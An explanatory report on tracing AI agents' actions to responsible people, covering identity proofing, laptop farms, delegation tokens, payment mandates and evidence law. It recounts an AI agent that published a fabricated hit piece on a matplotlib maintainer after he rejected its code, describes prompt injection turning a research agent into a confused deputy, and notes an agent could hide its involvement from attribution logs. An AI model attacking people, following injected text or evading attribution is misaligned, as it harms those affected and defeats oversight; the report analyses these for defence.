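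Proof-of-personhood systems try to establish that an account belongs to one person who has no other account. The best known is World ID, from the Worldcoin project. According to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a person downloads an app, finds a device called an Orb to scan their iris, and then receives a World ID. Proof of personhood is roughly what the "open path" in *The Human Root of Trust* needs. It would make it harder for one person to pose as thousands, but it wouldn't give Dana's supplier a person's name.

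People have also sold these credentials. In May 2023, Gizmodo covered a report by the Chinese outlet BlockBeats that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. Worldcoin replied that the sellers were passing on verified World IDs, not iris scans. In a statement quoted by cryptonewz (2023), the company said people received incentives to sign up for a World ID that then went to someone else's app. The project acknowledged the problem and outlined plans to contain it (The Block, *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market*, 2023).

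At $30 each, 10,000 IDs certified as belonging to unique humans would cost $300,000, less than the $500,000 for 10,000 security keys at $50 each. The Orb had probably worked correctly, since each ID was first issued to a different person. After the sale, the buyer controlled the account and the seller had no further part in it.

World has since added a feature called "human continuity", which Value The Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* describes as a check that the same individual is present across sessions. That should make it harder to sell an account outright, though a seller could still take regular payments to complete the checks.

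### Owner, enroller, approver and director

Four facts about an agent's action are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

| Fact | Where the evidence would come from | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the device | Purchase and lease records | Her employer |
| Who enrolled it | The registrar's or IT department's log | A technician, when the laptop was new |
| Who approved this action | A signature with the "user verified" flag, plus identity records | Perhaps nobody, if the site didn't ask |
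| Who directed the agent | The instructions that reached it, and where they came from | Dana, a colleague, an intruder or the author of a web page |

An approval for one purpose can easily be mistaken for approval of something else. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer who was doing design work with an AI agent on a work laptop. When the agent needed information about the company's Amazon cloud account, it used the credentials from the engineer's earlier sign-in. Amazon's log would presumably show the engineer's account, although the engineer had signed in for a different reason.

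Dana's morning login has the same weakness. If she unlocks the purchasing account with her fingerprint at 9 a.m. and the agent orders $40,000 of equipment at 3 p.m., the fingerprint is evidence that she was present at login, but it doesn't show who was in control when the agent placed the order.

### Genuine laptops with absent workers

Criminal cases in the United States show that a device and the person controlling it can be in different countries. For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at American companies by having them pose as Americans. The company mails a laptop to its new employee's supposed home, where a paid helper keeps it running so that the worker can use it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm.

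Christina Chapman ran one in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that a judge sentenced her in July 2025 to 102 months in prison. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, defrauded 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Agents who searched her home in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman had attached notes showing the company and identity used with each laptop. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

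As far as the published facts show, the laptops in her house were real company machines. If the employers had demanded attestation, the quotes could have been entirely accurate. A distance check would also have passed, because the machine that answered was in Arizona. Only the person using it was somewhere else, so nobody had to relay a quote from one machine to another.

Whether attestation could detect the remote control depends on how the worker connected. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three men who had installed remote-access software on company laptops without permission. If the operating system measured each program as it launched, a verifier might have noticed the unapproved software. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes helpers who instead connected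 laptops to keyboard-video-mouse switches, hardware that passes the screen, keystrokes and mouse movements to somebody elsewhere. Because such a switch works from outside the laptop, the list of measured software could stay the same.

A fingerprint check on every login would have made things harder for the workers, because somebody at the house would have had to respond each time. But the helpers at the house could have done that. WYSU (2025) reports that Chapman handled some of the logins herself. A helper who receives the laptop first can enrol their own fingerprint.

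Better identity proofing might not have caught the three men who pleaded guilty in November 2025, because they had lent the overseas workers their own identities and were willing to appear in person. Two of them took drug tests for the workers. One of the three, an active-duty soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two received $3,450 and $4,500. These were small sums compared with the roughly $1.28 million in salaries that the scheme earned.

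The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) reports that the workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, verify false identities and submit fingerprints, as well as host laptops. The FBI concludes that no single indicator can reliably identify these workers and recommends layers of checks throughout a person's employment, which it calls "identity in depth". The North Korean worker who gets the job may not be the one doing it either. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, quotes the FBI on workers who pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work.

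The scheme would transfer easily to AI agents. If every agent needed a registered chip and a verified human, someone short of money could register a laptop, pass the face scan and let a stranger's agent use the laptop and the verified identity.

Linking a device to a registered person would still help investigators somewhat. The hosts of the laptops lived within reach of American courts, and several are now in prison. According to the Justice Department (2026), searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas in September 2026 led to the seizure of about 187 devices. But eight others indicted in the keyboard-video-mouse switch case were still at large when the judge sentenced the two hosts. Tracing the devices led to the people who had lent their homes, while most of those who had directed the work were elsewhere. The law has to settle whether a host should also be liable for what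 a stranger's agent does.

### An agent whose operator stayed anonymous

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used graphing library matplotlib, and nobody could say whose agent it was. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a code change that Shambaugh rejected because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. Shambaugh recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent then looked into his past work and personal information and published a post, with some invented details, accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

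Much of what people learned about the agent came from GitHub, the site where it had submitted the code. Shambaugh collected its public activity using instructions from a reader. A later post on The Shamblog shows that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. This suggested that the agent was running by itself, but didn't reveal who had started it. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

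The operator came forward anonymously. In an account that The Shamblog published, they said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They also said they had switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and shared the agent's personality file, which included the instruction "Don't stand down." They had kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

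Shambaugh puts the probability that the agent wrote the post without direction at 75 percent, that the operator ordered or approved it at 20 percent, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5 percent. He based these estimates on indirect evidence, including apostrophes that were curly in the operator's statement and straight in the agent's posts. He also warned that the operator was "unverifiable" and might have made up the personality file. The operator posted the statement on the agent's blog, so they evidently controlled the blog, but neither controlling an account nor holding a hardware key reveals a person's name.

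Attestation could have settled part of this. The operator didn't know when some lines had been added to the personality file, which the agent was allowed to edit. If the machine had regularly measured the file and sent the signed measurements to an independent party, Shambaugh could have checked whether the published version was genuine and when it had changed. To find out whether the operator ordered the attack, he would have needed a complete record of the operator's messages.

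Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, so nobody can now examine them. If the operator rented the server, the hosting company probably has a billing record, which may be the most promising way to find a name.

Shambaugh has called for rules that would make agents traceable to their owners. His case is a good argument for such rules, because he was an ordinary member of the public with no contract with the operator and no account to look up. It is a weaker argument for hardware attestation, because a hosting company that checked its customers' identities could have provided the name without an attestation quote.

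### What was on the screen

Even if identity proofing was sound, nobody lent anything, and Dana herself pressed her finger to the reader when the $40,000 order went out, she may not have agreed to it. She approved what the screen showed, which may differ from the data the signature covers. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the flags record only the gesture.

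Dana's agent works through her browser. If an intruder has taken over the agent, it may be able to show her an order for $400 of printer paper while it prepares a different one for her to approve. Most security keys have no screen, so Dana would have no second display to check the order against.

In a similar case in February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. They had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, whose web interface Bybit used to approve transfers. The interface showed Bybit's staff what looked like a routine transfer, but signing it gave the thieves control of the money. Several authorised people approved it with hardware wallets, devices that keep signing keys off the computer. The wallets' small screens displayed the transaction in a form that was hard to interpret. Checking the hardware or the signers' identities more carefully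 would not have helped, because the keys were genuine and the right people held them.

The best remedy is to ask for fresh approval of each important action on a separate display that the agent can't control. Banks have used this method for years. Some German banks give customers a card reader that shows the amount and the recipient's account number before it produces an approval code. Since 2019, EU rules have generally required banks to tell the customer the amount and payee of an online payment and tie the approval code to both.

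For Dana's order, the supplier could send the details straight to an approval device that her employer had registered in her name. The device would show the goods, the price and the delivery address. After Dana passed a fingerprint check, it would compute

approval = Sign(H(order as displayed || nonce))

The supplier would accept the order only with this signature. A hijacked agent could still request $40,000 of equipment, but Dana would see the amount. The order details have to come from the supplier, because the agent could misstate them in its own summary. The agent also must not be able to operate the device. A phone that Dana used only for approvals would work, but one that the agent could operate would not.

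The first version of WebAuthn, in 2019, had an optional feature for showing the text of a transaction on the security key itself. Browsers didn't implement it, and the second version dropped it. Hardware wallets and bank card readers remain the main examples of devices that show the transaction on their own screens.

A video call is a poor substitute for such a device. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (November 2026) described hackers who used hijacked accounts to invite the owners' contacts to fake meetings, where they played secretly recorded webcam footage of earlier victims. The hackers had stolen more than $400 million in 18 months. If the supplier wants to speak to Dana, it should call a number it already has on file.

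### The cost of asking

Fresh approval for each action takes up the human attention that agents are supposed to save. If a purchasing agent takes 3,000 actions a day and Dana spends ten seconds approving each one, she spends more than eight hours a day on approvals.

People who receive too many requests also stop reading them. In 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor eventually accepted one. MJ Rathbun's operator gave up on approvals. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

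So the requests have to be rare enough for somebody to read them. If Dana's employer required approval only for orders above $5,000, she might get two requests a week and could spend several minutes on each. The limit would have to apply to running totals as well, because eight orders of $5,000 also come to $40,000. For smaller orders, the agent would act on a general permission Dana gave in advance, and the supplier would have no evidence that she knew about any particular order.

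A threshold works for purchases because a price is easy to compare with a limit. Thresholds are harder to set for other kinds of harm. The post about Shambaugh cost almost nothing to publish, and a rule that caught it would probably have had to cover every public post the agent wrote. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, partly so they could read its blog instead of getting messages from it.

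For the $40,000 order, though, a signed approval from a separate display would be the best evidence hardware can provide that a person was involved. It wouldn't show who directed the agent, but the supplier would have less need to know. Somebody who could unlock Dana's approval device would have seen the price and accepted it, whether the order originated with Dana, the model or a planted web page.

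## Does responsibility survive delegation between agents?

Most orders won't get the kind of approval Dana gives on a separate display. She sets a task and her agent does the work, perhaps handing part of it to an agent at another company, which may use somebody else's tools. Handing over a job doesn't normally release whoever was legally responsible for it. But after a few hand-offs, the supplier may be dealing with a program that has a valid login and no visible connection to Dana. Tracing the order back to her depends mainly on what each party signs when it passes authority on.

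### Passing authority with OAuth

OAuth is the usual way to let one program use an account at another service without the password. For example, a calendar app can use it to read flight bookings from an airline. A login service issues a token that lists what the app may do. This works well when a user delegates to a single app. For longer chains, the IETF's 2020 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) lets a program trade the token it received for a new one to use at the next service.

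The new token can name both the user and the program acting for the user. If Dana's assistant hired a research agent, the token that the research agent shows to a purchasing tool might look like this, in simplified form:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@employer.example",
  "scope": "orders",
  "exp": 1796482800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "danas-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" identifies the person the token is about, "scope" is what the token permits, and "exp" is when it expires. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and any "act" nested inside it identifies an earlier actor.

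Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors, listed in nested entries, are "informational only". Even if the owner of the purchasing tool knew that Dana's assistant had been hacked, the standard wouldn't let the tool refuse the order because of the assistant's nested entry.

The entry is still useful to an investigator, but it is weak evidence. The login service signs the whole token, and the standard doesn't require the assistant or the research agent to sign its own part of the history. The investigator therefore has to trust that the login service recorded the chain correctly.

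The agent can also disappear from the record if it exchanges Dana's token without presenting one of its own. The new token identifies only Dana, so the next service can't distinguish the agent from her. The standard's term for this is impersonation.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving a chain of actors across several exchanges or checking it afterwards. It proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain a service sees and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that OAuth's token types have no consistent way to describe an acting agent.

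### Limits that can only shrink

A user can sign the grant directly instead of leaving the whole record to a login service. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three tokens. One identifies the user, as in an ordinary login, and another describes the agent. The third is a delegation token that the user signs, which for Dana would be roughly

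grant = Sign(H(user token), H(agent token), limits, expiry)

The two hashes tie the grant to one person and one agent. The grant can also include an address where a service can check whether Dana has cancelled it.

If the agent passes the job on, the next grant should be narrower. Zhou's agent certificates, which also contain the hash of an agent's tool list, enforce this with four limits. They cover the most sensitive credentials an agent may use, how many more levels of delegation it may create, which models it may run and how fast it may act. A certificate that a parent agent issues to a child is valid only if

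- tier(child) ≤ tier(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)
- models(child) ⊆ models(parent)
- rate(child) ≤ rate(parent)

Anyone with the whole chain of certificates can check these conditions without trusting the agents in it. In Zhou's basic version, verification takes about 97 microseconds. According to IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), when agents use ordinary tokens, often only the issuer's own policy stops a later step from carrying more authority than an earlier one, and an outsider can't confirm from the token that this limit was kept.

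The comparison is easy for amounts of money but much harder for job descriptions. Otsuka and colleagues note that services have no shared vocabulary for permissions, so a program can't reliably tell whether one company's "basic procurement" is narrower than another's "order management".

Giving each agent a smaller limit than the agent that hired it doesn't cap total spending. An assistant with a $5,000 limit could hire three research agents and give each of them $2,000. Each grant would pass the check because it is below $5,000, yet together the three agents could spend $6,000. Somebody has to keep a running total for the whole group. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that tracks budgets this way, though its guarantee assumes that it checks requests one at a time.

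### Signed purchase mandates

The most detailed scheme for shopping is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code, not an AI model, has to do all the checking. If Dana won't be present for the purchase, it works as follows:

1. Dana sees the proposed limits on a screen that no AI model controls. She approves them, which creates a signed "open mandate". It contains the agent's public key and can restrict the goods, the sellers and the amount.
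2. The agent shops. When it has filled a basket, the seller signs a description of the contents and the price.
3. The agent signs a "closed mandate", which includes a hash of the seller's description, and presents it with Dana's open mandate.
4. The seller checks the signatures, the hash and each of Dana's limits on the purchase. Under the rules in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a limit that the seller's software doesn't recognise counts as a failure.
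5. The seller returns a signed receipt, whether it accepts or refuses.

A separate pair of mandates covers the payment, and the company that supplies the payment details checks them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the job, and one of its examples lasts an hour. The agent must not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent could ignore that rule, so the company would also have to watch for repeated use.

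This would have protected well against Dana's $40,000 order if her agent had bought directly from the supplier. But the current version of AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope, so it doesn't cover a purchase that passes through a research agent at another company.

### Standards at the end of 2026

Several organisations are working on the missing parts. In September, the IETF's OAuth working group held a series of online meetings to reconsider its older assumptions and scheduled more for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the group discusses it. The drafts by Prasad and colleagues and by McGuinness are at that early stage.

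The IETF's November meeting included an exploratory session on tracing agents, called AUDIT. The organisers had requested such a session in Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), but that request was declined in July. An accompanying IETF architecture draft covers audit records, attestation and agents' financial transactions.

In August, NIST's Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. Otsuka and colleagues report that NIST's project on agent identity treats the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to business use. They also report that Singapore's cybersecurity agency prohibits agents from passing privileges to each other without explicit authorisation.

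Payments are further along. Google announced that it was donating its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Mastercard contributed a companion system called Verifiable Intent, and the alliance's payments working group will develop both. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how a user's consent is given and passed on, while Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that banks and sellers can check for themselves. But in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, says the basic problem remains that when an agent starts a transaction, nobody has a reliable way to confirm who is behind it.

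### Dana's chain from start to finish

No finished standard covers a purchase like the following, but existing methods could be combined to support it. Dana needs ten monitors, and her employer has signed a credential that lets her spend up to $5,000. She authorises the assistant on her laptop, which passes the task to a research agent at a price-comparison company. The research agent chooses a monitor and places the order through a purchasing tool run by a third company.

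| Hand-off | Who signs | What the hardware attests | Limit carried forward | What an investigator can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana to her assistant | Dana, with a key on her approval device | The key is in that device, which checked its user | Monitors only, $3,000 in total, three named suppliers, until 6 p.m., two more hand-offs | Whose enrolled device approved these limits, and for which agent |
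| Assistant to research agent | The assistant, with a key in the laptop's TPM | The laptop started approved software and launched the approved assistant | One order, $2,500, the same suppliers, one hour, one more hand-off | What the assistant asked for, and whether it stayed within Dana's grant |
| Research agent to purchasing tool | The research agent, with a key in an enclave | The program and model that the research company ran | Ten monitors, $2,400, one supplier, ten minutes, no more hand-offs | Which company's agent chose the goods and, if the company kept them, the pages it read |
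| Purchasing tool to supplier | The tool; the supplier signs a receipt | The version of the tool that checked the limits | This order only | The exact order, and whether the supplier accepted it |

Each grant travels with the order, so the supplier can check the signatures and confirm that

$2,400 ≤ $2,500 ≤ $3,000 ≤ $5,000

An order for $40,000 would fail at the purchasing tool. If the tool was faulty, the order would fail again at the supplier.

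In a dispute, an investigator could start with the supplier's copy and follow the signatures back through the research company and the assistant to Dana's device, which her employer's records connect to her. If one grant exceeded the one before it, the investigator could see which party had issued the excessive grant.

The reasons for the purchase are harder to recover because the signatures don't contain the assistant's full instructions, the web pages the research agent read or the model's replies. Three companies hold that material, and any of them may delete it. Dana's employer would need contracts requiring its partners to keep their records for as long as a dispute might last.

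### A step on an unattested machine

Suppose the research company runs its agent on an ordinary server, with the signing key in a file. The limits still work, because the supplier can compare the amounts without knowing anything about the server. The supplier also knows which company's key signed the grant, but not whether the signature came from the approved agent, an altered one or a thief with a copy of the file.

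Zhou proves that one agent whose behaviour nobody can verify breaks end-to-end verification for every agent after it. Even perfect attestation of the purchasing tool would show only that the tool correctly processed a request of doubtful origin.

Attestation is most useful here. The research company could move its agent into an enclave and supply a quote that covers the agent's key, its software and the grant it issued. The supplier would then know what had signed the request, subject to the problems of forgery and relaying.

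*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports a simulation in which the organisation receiving a request checked the sender's configuration against a list in the sender's identity token. With this check, the system stopped 100 percent of model swaps, up from 0 percent, and 100 percent of altered standing instructions, up from 27 percent. A real delegation chain would need the same check at every hand-off.

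*Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform governs agents' identity, authority and access with software controls called OpenShell and optional hardware monitoring. Because the hardware monitoring is optional, a supplier can't assume that an agent on the platform comes with hardware evidence.

### A shared account that erases the person

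The research company might instead give Dana's employer a single access key that thirty employees' assistants share. When the research agent receives a job, its log shows the employer's account, and every later grant starts from that account. Dana's $3,000 limit also no longer applies, so the $40,000 order goes through if the account allows $50,000 a month.

The supplier may not care, since it can still invoice the employer, but the employer can't tell which of thirty people's assistants made the request. Nearly half of the organisations in the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite ran their agents on shared keys, so this may be the most common way responsibility is lost in practice.

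A better token format wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because many services don't use OAuth. When AUDIT's organisers circulated their plans, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on how to maintain a delegation chain if one step relies on cookies, access keys or a company's own session tokens.

Attestation can partly restore the link between a request and an employee. If every assistant also signs its requests with the TPM in the laptop it runs on, the employer can see that a request came from laptop 4471 and look up who had it. This fails if all thirty assistants run on one company server, because the quote would identify only the server. The server would have to record which employee started each job, and attestation could then help show that the recording software was genuine.

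### Dana or her agent?

Even with a personal account, it can be unclear who acted, because Dana and her agent may both use the account from the same laptop. In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Steele (2026) built a way to tell an engineer's actions from those of an AI agent on the same computer. It would have helped the engineer whose agent reused an earlier sign-in to Amazon's cloud.

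The method relies on a label that coding agents usually pass to the programs they start. In Claude Code, Codex and Amp, this label identifies the current session. Steele wrote a small Mac program that looks for such labels whenever something on the laptop requests access to Amazon's cloud. Steele's program sends what it finds to an identity service, which adds the information to the login, and Amazon's log then records it.

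Steele's sample log entry lists the user as "aidan" and the agent as "amp", along with the agent's session number and the laptop's serial number. It also records that the evidence for the agent came from the label. A company could use this information to let an engineer open certain files by hand while refusing the same request from the engineer's agent.

Attestation prevents the agent from replacing the reporting program with one that makes false reports. App Attest, new in macOS 27, lets the identity service verify that a request came from an unaltered copy of Steele's program. The program keeps its login key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, where other applications can't use it, and encrypts the cloud credentials it saves on disk so that an agent can't simply read them.

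But the hardware attests only the program that looks for the label, and the agent supplies the label. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" and notes that a malicious agent could start a tool without the label. The system is meant to help companies run their operations, not to lock down laptops. Steele also says AI wrote all the demonstration code, which he hasn't reviewed closely.

The method should work well for ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because the agent has no reason to hide its involvement. It is riskier to use as evidence against a person. If an intruder took over Dana's agent and removed the label, the log could make it look as if Dana had placed the $40,000 order herself. Her employer should take a missing label to mean only that no agent was detected, and look for other evidence before blaming her.

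### A grant too broad to decide anything

Now suppose Dana signed a grant telling her assistant to "buy whatever the office needs". Every later signature is valid, and the investigator can prove she gave the instruction. But nobody can tell from the grant whether it covered $40,000 of equipment.

Attestation hardly helps, because the problem is what Dana's words meant. A quote can show that nobody changed the text and that the approved software received it. OAuth scopes can be just as vague. The scope in the token above is the single word "orders", with no amount, product or seller.

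South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too unreliable to use alone, since people and models may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently. They suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into precise rules, which the user then corrects and approves. Dana might write "office supplies, nothing extravagant" and get back a list of product categories, a limit of $500 per item and a total of $5,000. Her review is essential because the model might misinterpret "nothing extravagant" and set a limit of $50,000.

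How an agent reaches a goal can matter as much as the goal. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an assistant preparing a report can process the records itself or send them to an outside service, which discloses them to another company. Dana may have authorised research into monitors without agreeing that her assistant could send the research company her employer's purchasing history. A grant that names only the result doesn't specify whether the assistant may do this.

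### Hostile text

In the last case, Dana's grant is precise, every agent has its own key and every machine passes attestation. But the research agent follows instructions hidden in a web page to choose a particular seller's overpriced monitors. This is prompt injection, and it makes the agent what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

The attacker doesn't need Dana's authority, because the agent already has it. The measurements don't change, and the signatures correctly show that the research agent made the choice. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* treats instructions hidden in a request's data as a separate problem that its attestation checks don't address. The simulated system contained 84 percent of attacks across 14 scenarios with all its other checks added, and 43 percent without them.

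Zhou and Zhang argue that information can influence a decision without having the power to authorise anything. An agent may take a delivery address from a company directory, but it can't raise Dana's spending limit because a web page says so. To enforce this, software outside the model has to track where each piece of information came from. They describe a system called ToolFence that checks the source of sensitive values before a tool runs. When the agent orders Dana's monitors, ToolFence could require the delivery address to come from her employer's records.

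The choice of monitor is harder to protect. The research agent's job is to read web pages and be influenced by them, so a rule against being influenced would make it useless. A dishonest review can still lead it to a poor purchase within Dana's limits. If the research company kept the page, an investigator could probably work out what happened, though an attestation quote wouldn't show whether the page had misled the agent or the agent had judged badly.

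### What narrow grants restore, and what they cost

Narrow, expiring and revocable grants can fix much of this problem. A precise limit makes it clear whether Dana authorised a $40,000 order, regardless of why the agent placed it. Giving each person a separate grant makes it possible to tell who was involved, even when they share an account. Short expiry times make a stolen grant less useful and keep permissions from remaining valid after the job is done.

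They also limit the loss when something goes wrong. After Dana cancels a grant, the most that an agent can still spend is

loss ≤ min(*B*, *r* × *d*)

where *B* is what remains of the budget, *r* is the fastest rate at which the agent may spend and *d* is the time until every service refuses the grant. For the research agent, *B* is at most $2,500. For the shared account, with $50,000 a month and no limit on speed, it could be the whole $50,000. Expiry alone wouldn't have stopped the $40,000 order, which takes only seconds to place.

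Cancelling an approval is difficult. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time won't detect that Dana has withdrawn hers. If it checks every order with the issuer instead, purchases stop whenever the issuer's system is down, and the issuer learns where Dana's agent shops. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent further down the chain may keep working after its parent agent's plans have changed, and that a queued message may go out after its approval has lapsed. Cutting off every agent in the chain can also be too drastic if other people use the same agents. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that lets a shared agent continue as long as at least one other valid authorisation leads to it.

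Narrow grants also require Dana to know in advance what the job will involve, but she may have hired an agent because she doesn't. If the best monitor costs $2,600, the research agent must stop and ask, or settle for a worse one. Too many questions bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them. If the assistant can widen the grant itself to avoid asking, the limit no longer protects anyone.

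Precise limits reveal information too. A supplier who sees that Dana would pay up to $2,500 has little reason to offer the monitors for $2,400. AP2 reduces this risk by letting the agent show each party only the limits it has to check. The payment mandate goes to the payment companies, so the seller needn't see the budget. In a longer chain, every company that has to verify a limit must either see it or trust someone else's check.

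Finally, expired grants are harder to verify a year later. An investigator has to show that the grant was valid when the order went out, so someone must have kept the old certificates, the record of cancellations and an independent timestamp. An employer could set all this up once and reuse it for purchases with predictable products and prices, such as monitors and printer paper. For an open-ended job such as "find us a better supplier", Dana would probably have to let the agent search freely, then issue a separate grant for the purchase once she knew what it proposed to buy.

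## What attestation adds in a legal dispute

Suppose Dana's employer refuses to pay the $40,000 invoice and the supplier sues. In an American civil court, the supplier has to persuade a judge or jury that its account is more likely true than not. That standard is far lower than the one cryptographers use, and suppliers have long met it with order forms, delivery notes and a witness from the accounts department. Since such evidence may already be enough, a signed attestation quote is useful only if it adds something to it.

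An attestation quote and an action record could help the supplier get the order admitted as evidence, prove whose act it was, show whether a promised safeguard ran, or shift the burden of proof to the other side.

### Authenticating the record

Anyone who offers a record as evidence has to show that it is what they say it is. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough proof for a reasonable jury to agree. One way to provide that proof is to describe the process or system that made the record and show that it produces accurate results.

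Since December 2017, parties have often been able to authenticate electronic evidence with a written certification from a qualified person instead of live testimony. Rule 902(13) allows this for records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) allows it for data copied from a device or file. The committee notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016) explain that parties were paying for authentication witnesses whom the other side then didn't challenge. The notes describe matching hash values as the ordinary way to show that a copy is exact.

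The supplier's material suits these rules. An engineer at its checking service could certify how the service verifies a quote. The TPM manufacturer's certificate can't replace this statement, because the rules require a certification from a person, who also has to address accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes a Mississippi federal court that refused to treat a UPS truck's tracking data as self-authenticating because the certifications didn't cover the system's accuracy.

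A good certification settles only where the record came from. According to the committee notes, a defendant can accept that a web page is authentic and still deny having put the statement there. The same applies to files on a defendant's hard drive. The committee writes that authentication "establishes only that the output came from the computer", which also fairly describes what a TPM quote can do.

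The hearsay rule is a separate obstacle. It concerns statements by people, so it probably doesn't affect an attestation quote, which a chip generates. It may affect an action record that repeats what a person said, for example that Dana approved a purchase. The supplier can generally use the employer's records against the employer. To use the same records in its own defense, the employer will usually have to show that it kept such records routinely as part of its business.

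Attestation is strong evidence of authenticity, but the supplier will seldom need it to prove that an order is authentic. The Texas Law Review essay found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that dealt with authentication by describing a system. In two of them, the party offering the evidence had relied on that method. Thirteen of the 19 mentioned a simpler method, testimony from a witness who knows what the item is. The supplier's sales manager could testify that this is the order the website received, and most judges would require nothing more.

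The evidence in those cases included spreadsheets of encrypted messages, bank data and an Apple AirTag that a woman used to track missing mail. We have to infer from cases about other devices how a judge would treat an attestation quote from the machine an AI agent runs on.

### Proposed Rule 707 and the agent's own explanation

In August 2025, federal rule-makers proposed a stricter test, Rule 707, under which "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the committee redrafted the rule in May to cover only AI output. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced that output. The committee didn't put the new version forward, and would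 have to publish it for comment again before it could take effect.

The rule's future looks doubtful. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. According to the Texas Law Review essay, the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

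The redraft probably wouldn't apply to a TPM quote anyway, because it defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a TPM hashes and signs data. The redraft could apply to a fraud-detection model's opinion that an intruder had taken over Dana's agent.

Attestation could also apply to the agent's own account of events. Suppose Dana's manager asks the agent why it bought $40,000 of equipment, the agent answers that Dana told it to, and the manager repeats this in court. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a law review article by Jeffrey Bellin, who thinks American evidence rules handle AI well in most respects but have a gap when non-experts testify about what an AI concluded, such as when a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The manager's testimony would fall into the same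 gap. Attestation could show that the approved model generated the answer, but the answer could still be false.

### Whose act was it?

Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this in any manner, including by showing how effective a security procedure was. The statute defines a security procedure broadly enough to include encryption, identifying codes and calling the customer back, so a system that checks a signed attestation quote before accepting an order should qualify.

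The drafters add in their official comments that a procedure's strength affects only how much weight it deserves. They also foresaw the argument Dana's employer is likely to make, noting that a party might need a security procedure to overcome a claim that a hacker intervened.

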